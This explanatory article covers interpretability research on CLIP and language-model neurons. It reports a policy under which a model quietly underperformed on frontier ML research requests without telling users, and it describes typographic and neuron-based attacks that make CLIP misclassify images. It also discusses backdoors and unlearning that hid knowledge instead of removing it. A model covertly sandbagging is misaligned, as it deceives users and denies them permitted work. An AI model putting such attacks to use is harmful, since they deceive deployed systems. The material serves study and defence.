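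They then digitally added text to photographs, always repeating it at the same eight positions. A photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it got a probability of 95.5% for iPod and 0.2% for meerkat. Writing "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua changed the most likely class from chihuahua, at 17.5%, to pizza, at 83.7%.

The team tested the attack systematically on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack counted as a success if the target became the most likely class and CLIP had not already assigned the photograph to that class.

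| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

We can predict this failure from the sum for piggy banks. Suppose a photograph of a poodle scores 6 for "poodle" and 0 for "piggy bank". If "$$$" raises the finance neuron's activation to 4, the piggy-bank score rises to 8 and the model labels the poodle a piggy bank.

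The team found three of the four attacks in the table by looking for neurons that respond to text. "Trash", "meow" and "$$$" don't name the target classes, so CLIP can't simply be matching the text to the class name. This is good evidence for the team's explanation, although testing words that don't activate the relevant neurons would have strengthened it. The success rates come from attacks chosen because they worked, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

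CLIP may still detect the apple in a picture it misclassifies. "iPod" is a reasonable choice for the word that best fits a picture of an apple labelled "iPod", and a longer caption that mentions both might fit better. This argument is weaker for the results in the table, which came from a classifier trained on ImageNet labels and not from captions. It is also weaker in practice, because many people will use CLIP to choose from a fixed list.

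The team compared the attacks to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word means a different colour. CLIP can't take longer over the harder cases, and makes many errors instead.

### Later attacks and defences

Adjusting an image's pixels directly is an easier way to fool CLIP than adding text. In *Pixels still beat text*, an independent tester tried both, pasting handwritten class names onto small photographs for the text attack. The pixel changes generally flipped the classification very easily and left the image looking much the same. But adjusting pixels this way requires access to the model's internal calculations, while anyone with a pen can carry out a typographic attack.

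Researchers have since built better tests of handwritten attacks. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of each scene: a photograph with a real written label, the same photograph with the label removed, and one with digital text in its place. Since the object stays the same, any drop in accuracy from the clean version must come from the text. The third version lets researchers check whether digital attacks, which are much easier to produce, are a fair substitute for handwriting.

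Other attacks don't use text. In 2025, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traced how each neuron affects the output through later parts of the network. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, but the concepts it affected were often unrelated. The researchers used these overlaps to generate images that CLIP would misclassify. For example, if a neuron pushes CLIP towards both "ship" and "car", adding things associated with ships to an image can make CLIP more likely to classify it as a car.

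This supports the view that many CLIP neurons are polysemantic in a way that matters for behaviour. It doesn't settle why they are. Ships and cars are both vehicles, so a neuron that covers both may have one broad function.

The most direct defence against typographic attacks is to switch off the parts of the network that represent written words. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied this idea to a version of CLIP with a different architecture from RN50-x4. Suppressing selected sparse-autoencoder features made the model more resistant to the attacks. Only 10–15% of neurons and of features were steerable, meaning that changing them had a precise effect on the output. The sparse autoencoders provided thousands more steerable units than the original network, mainly because they had many more units in total. The larger number is still an advantage for an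 engineer who needs a specific control.

### Learned biases

By a conservative count, about 4% of the neurons in the layer Goh and colleagues studied respond to regions of the world. They fire for a region's place names, flags, clothing, food and faces, and for its location on an unlabelled map. Only around 4% of these regional neurons respond to Africa, which has about 15% of the world's population, while some Western countries have neurons for individual regions within them.

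The team labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strong activations were mostly for flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are far more common, mostly reflected ethnicity. Anyone who looked only at the top images would have missed this. Cammarata was the first on the team to notice that a neuron's behaviour can change sharply between medium and strong activations.

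Other neurons encode prejudices more obviously. An "immigration" neuron responds to Latin America, and a "Middle East" neuron is associated with terrorism. One neuron fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Another responds to "terrorism" and "attack" as well as "Islam" and "Muslim".

To check that the last association wasn't limited to one neuron, they fed CLIP images of written words and compared the activations across the whole layer. They subtracted the average for 10,000 words, which removes what all black text on a white background has in common. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. "Muslims" scored 0.52 against "terrorist", higher than any other word that didn't contain "terror".

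A neuron that represents a sensitive subject does not necessarily make the model behave worse. CLIP's hate speech neuron, for example, could help it match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. But CLIP does use some sensitive associations when it represents emotions as sums of neurons. The sum for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, and the sum for "confident" includes one for being overweight.

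In an audit covered in VentureBeat's *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model*, researchers had CLIP classify photographs of people, with non-human and crime-related categories among the options. CLIP chose a non-human category for 4.9% of all the photographs and about 14% of those of Black people. It chose a crime-related category for 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

The neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas is an obvious possible cause of the first result, but nobody has shown that it is responsible. Suppressing the neuron and repeating the audit would be a good test. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Axios that understanding how these systems work could help people intervene against such biases.

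### How one neuron comes to cover several concepts

Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to subjects with what Goh and colleagues called "suspicious links" between them. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to both actors and velociraptors. The written words look alike, but the neurons also respond to other things associated with each subject that don't resemble each other. The team called these neurons "conjoined".

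They suggested that such a neuron might begin early in training, when the model can't yet tell the similar words apart, and then come to respond to things associated with each word. They also considered that some words might remain hard to distinguish, or that sharing a neuron might save space, as superposition predicts. They hadn't ruled out coincidence, since each subject has many aspects that could overlap with another's.

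Cammarata now calls this a "forgotten subsection" and says it was the first appearance of recursive generalization, his explanation for most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated subjects. In 2021 he hadn't watched neurons develop during training, so the team had to rely on the finished neurons alone. The same passage cites InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron as an example of two truly unrelated subjects, an interpretation Cammarata has since rejected.

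## Readable neurons in language models and his case for alignment

In an image model like InceptionV1, a person can often look at a few pictures and guess what a neuron detects. Large language models have far more neurons, and working out what one does can mean reading many passages of text. Cammarata's idea at OpenAI was to give this work to another language model.

### Automated explanations in 2023

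Colleagues on OpenAI's alignment team refined the idea into a method, which they and Cammarata published in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that show the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short explanation, such as "boats".
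2. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The researchers call this simulating the neuron.
3. A program scores the explanation by how closely the predicted activations match the real ones.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "the boat sank" are 0, 8 and 0. The explanation "boats" might lead GPT-4 to predict 0, 9 and 0, a close match. If the neuron also responded strongly to "sank", the same prediction would score much worse.

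Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, the median neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list poor automated explanations among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons.

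A neuron may score low because it responds to unrelated things, but GPT-4 may also have explained a simple neuron poorly or made poor predictions from a good explanation. The 1.7% therefore depends on the quality of the method as well as on the neurons.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's 2026 figures count neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. InceptionV1 replaces negative totals with zero, but many current language models compute each activation by multiplying two numbers:

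activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The gate and "up" values are both weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate is 4, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 7.9, and an up value of −2 gives about −7.9. The neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts the same list when it is negative, so positive and negative activations can have different effects.

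From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

He warns that the percentages depend on where researchers set their thresholds, especially for weak activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one function if researchers count only strong activations, and several related functions if they include weak ones. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it. When he looked closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

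Imperfect tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. The audit tool listed some "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, but many were places where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it only examined earlier text. Corrections like this are reasonable, but they mostly make neurons look cleaner, because researchers have more reason to search for a hidden link when a neuron looks messy than when it looks clean. Checking a sample of the apparently clean neurons just as closely would show how many have a second job that the tool missed.

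The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, which is based on how well explanations predicted activations in a different model. The audit counts the jobs each pole appears to have, and a pole can have one recognisable job even if its activation on each token is hard to predict.

### The companion paper's experiments

Tigges and colleagues tested more of these claims experimentally in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

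They began by testing whether weak activations matter. In each layer and for each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is a measure of prediction error:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss was 2 before the change, for example, the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to about 12.8%. That is a small drop after removing 92.2% of the activations. It also supports Cammarata's focus on strong activations, since they appear to contribute most to the model's predictions.

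Next, the team looked at what each neuron does within circuits. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into "modes", each a distinct function. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The exceptions they describe include a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

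The number of modes partly depends on how readily the analysis groups different cases together. The paper's baselines include a set of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons and a useful control for this. If they had as few modes as neurons do, the small number would reflect the method and not anything special about neurons.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways. In one test, a judge model that had read a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. A description of the Titanic neuron as "ships" would probably pass. A harder test would be to distinguish passages about the Titanic from passages about other ships.

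The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have undone. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.08 of that, the description would undo about 0.058. This test shows whether differences between the real and predicted activations affect the model's predictions, which comparing activations alone can't show. The 2023 project ran a similar check alongside its main score, putting simulated activations into the model and measuring how its output changed.

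The agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Like feature visualization for image models, this is causal evidence that the described property activates the neuron, but it can't reveal a second function that the description leaves out.

Goodfire sells interpretability products and published both the essay and the companion paper, so it benefits if people believe that neurons are readable. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis, but results from researchers outside Goodfire are still especially valuable.

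### What a neuron adds to the output

The most useful independent results come from Shone and Dunlap, who did their work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this helps. It fires for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John), and in both cases it adds the word "John". Anyone looking only at those inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, and an automated description of when it fires didn't mention John.

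Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This agrees with Cammarata's view that arbitrary mixtures are rare, but his audit measured something different. Shone and Dunlap counted occasions on which a neuron contributed to the output, so their result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one function. A neuron can also have a simple effect on the output while responding to a range of inputs that is hard to describe.

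They then addressed two other reasons for avoiding neurons. One is that the same concept might be represented differently in each layer, making a computation hard to follow through the model. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The other is that models spread facts over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A researcher might therefore be able to read how the model recalls a fact, even though no single neuron contains it.

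### How many neurons each token needs

The companion paper measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's figure of 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The same pattern appeared in every family of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

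| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, a group of neurons that is active for every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. If researchers rank all the active neurons together, 12% of them are enough to stay within the same limit on loss.

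The group also suspects that the router makes neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

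These experiments measure sparsity, not whether a person can understand the neurons. All 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token could have clear functions, so the results don't fully support the post's title. The group plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure directly. Even once the neurons have labels, a full account of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

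### Critics of the essay

Several critics doubt that readable neurons would bring researchers much closer to understanding a whole model. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The companion paper, which appeared later, answers the first criticism fairly well because it gives methods and measurements that other researchers can check. It does less to answer the second, because describing neurons one at a time doesn't explain how they work together.

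Newsroom America also reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is hard to assess because there is no agreed way to measure understanding as a percentage. But it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which concerns whether each neuron has a recognisable function. Someone could know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

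Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture for interpretability. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They now choose specific problems that matter for AI safety and measure whether their methods help solve them. By that standard, better descriptions of neurons are valuable only if they improve results on those problems.

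Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question. That question is important because two neurons with clear functions can still have a combined effect that neither description predicts.

Linda Linsefors largely agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects superposition elsewhere. She argues that if a model packed extra features into its neurons as well as its residual stream, interference between them would create too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also notes that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components produced fewer active components than there are neurons, so each component could have its own neuron.

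Linsefors sees much more need for compression in the residual stream, because every layer shares it. If the stream has 1,000 dimensions and each of 50 layers has 4,000 neurons, 200,000 neurons write to the same 1,000 numbers. So researchers may understand two neurons in different layers and still struggle to isolate the signal between them. Shone and Dunlap's finding that outputs keep roughly the same meaning across layers should make this easier, but it doesn't remove the interference from other neurons.

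### What he thinks follows for alignment

Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, and one way to check this is to examine how a model reaches its answers. According to Newsroom America, Cammarata was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail but now believes his message offers hope to people working on AI safety.

Cammarata's main practical conclusion is that researchers can study a network directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. He wants them to look at the original neurons and circuits, watch data flow through them, and test explanations with experiments at "agentic scale", meaning that AI agents would do much of the work. He hopes this can produce useful understanding in time to help with alignment.

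This plan needs agents because there are so many neurons. If a model had a million neurons and a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 80 years full-time. Many agents could do it in parallel, testing their explanations with experiments as they go. But people would then have to trust explanations they mostly hadn't checked. Tests like Goodfire's simulation experiment help because the score depends on how the original model behaves, not on whether an explanation sounds convincing.

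In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used a Claude agent or a simple search to choose neurons, based on information such as the passages that activate each neuron and what it adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

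Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One kind was a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The auditor could look for it by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the model before the extra training. Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of those they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. These results are encouraging for Cammarata's approach, though a behaviour that develops during a model's original training may be harder to find because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

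Safety work also has to cover unusual inputs, which may be missing from the text researchers use to study neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks how it performs on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. The writer proposes judging an explanation by whether researchers learn more from it about what the model will do than they would from reading the prompt. Goodfire's agents did write text unlike anything in their collection, but they were trying to activate functions they already knew about, so they could still miss a dangerous function that appears only in rare circumstances.

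### Limits on AI help and OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

Research of this kind also depends on access to capable AI models. In June 2026, Cammarata posted about the possibility that Anthropic was limiting its models for machine-learning research without telling users. Willison (2026) quoted the original policy for Claude Fable 5, which made the model less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on training systems or AI chip design. The model would still respond, and users would not be able to see the restriction.

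Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. Anthropic soon agreed to make the restrictions visible, as Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

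The examples Willison quoted don't mention interpretability, so the policy may not have affected work like Cammarata's. But hidden limits would be a serious problem for research that relies on agents. If an agent failed to find a neuron's function, researchers couldn't tell whether the neuron was hard to understand or the agent had been limited.

The Information reported talks between OpenAI and Goodfire. A deal could also let Goodfire's researchers test their methods on OpenAI's private models, whose neurons outsiders can't examine. Sam Altman's interest in Cammarata's work is not evidence that Cammarata is right.
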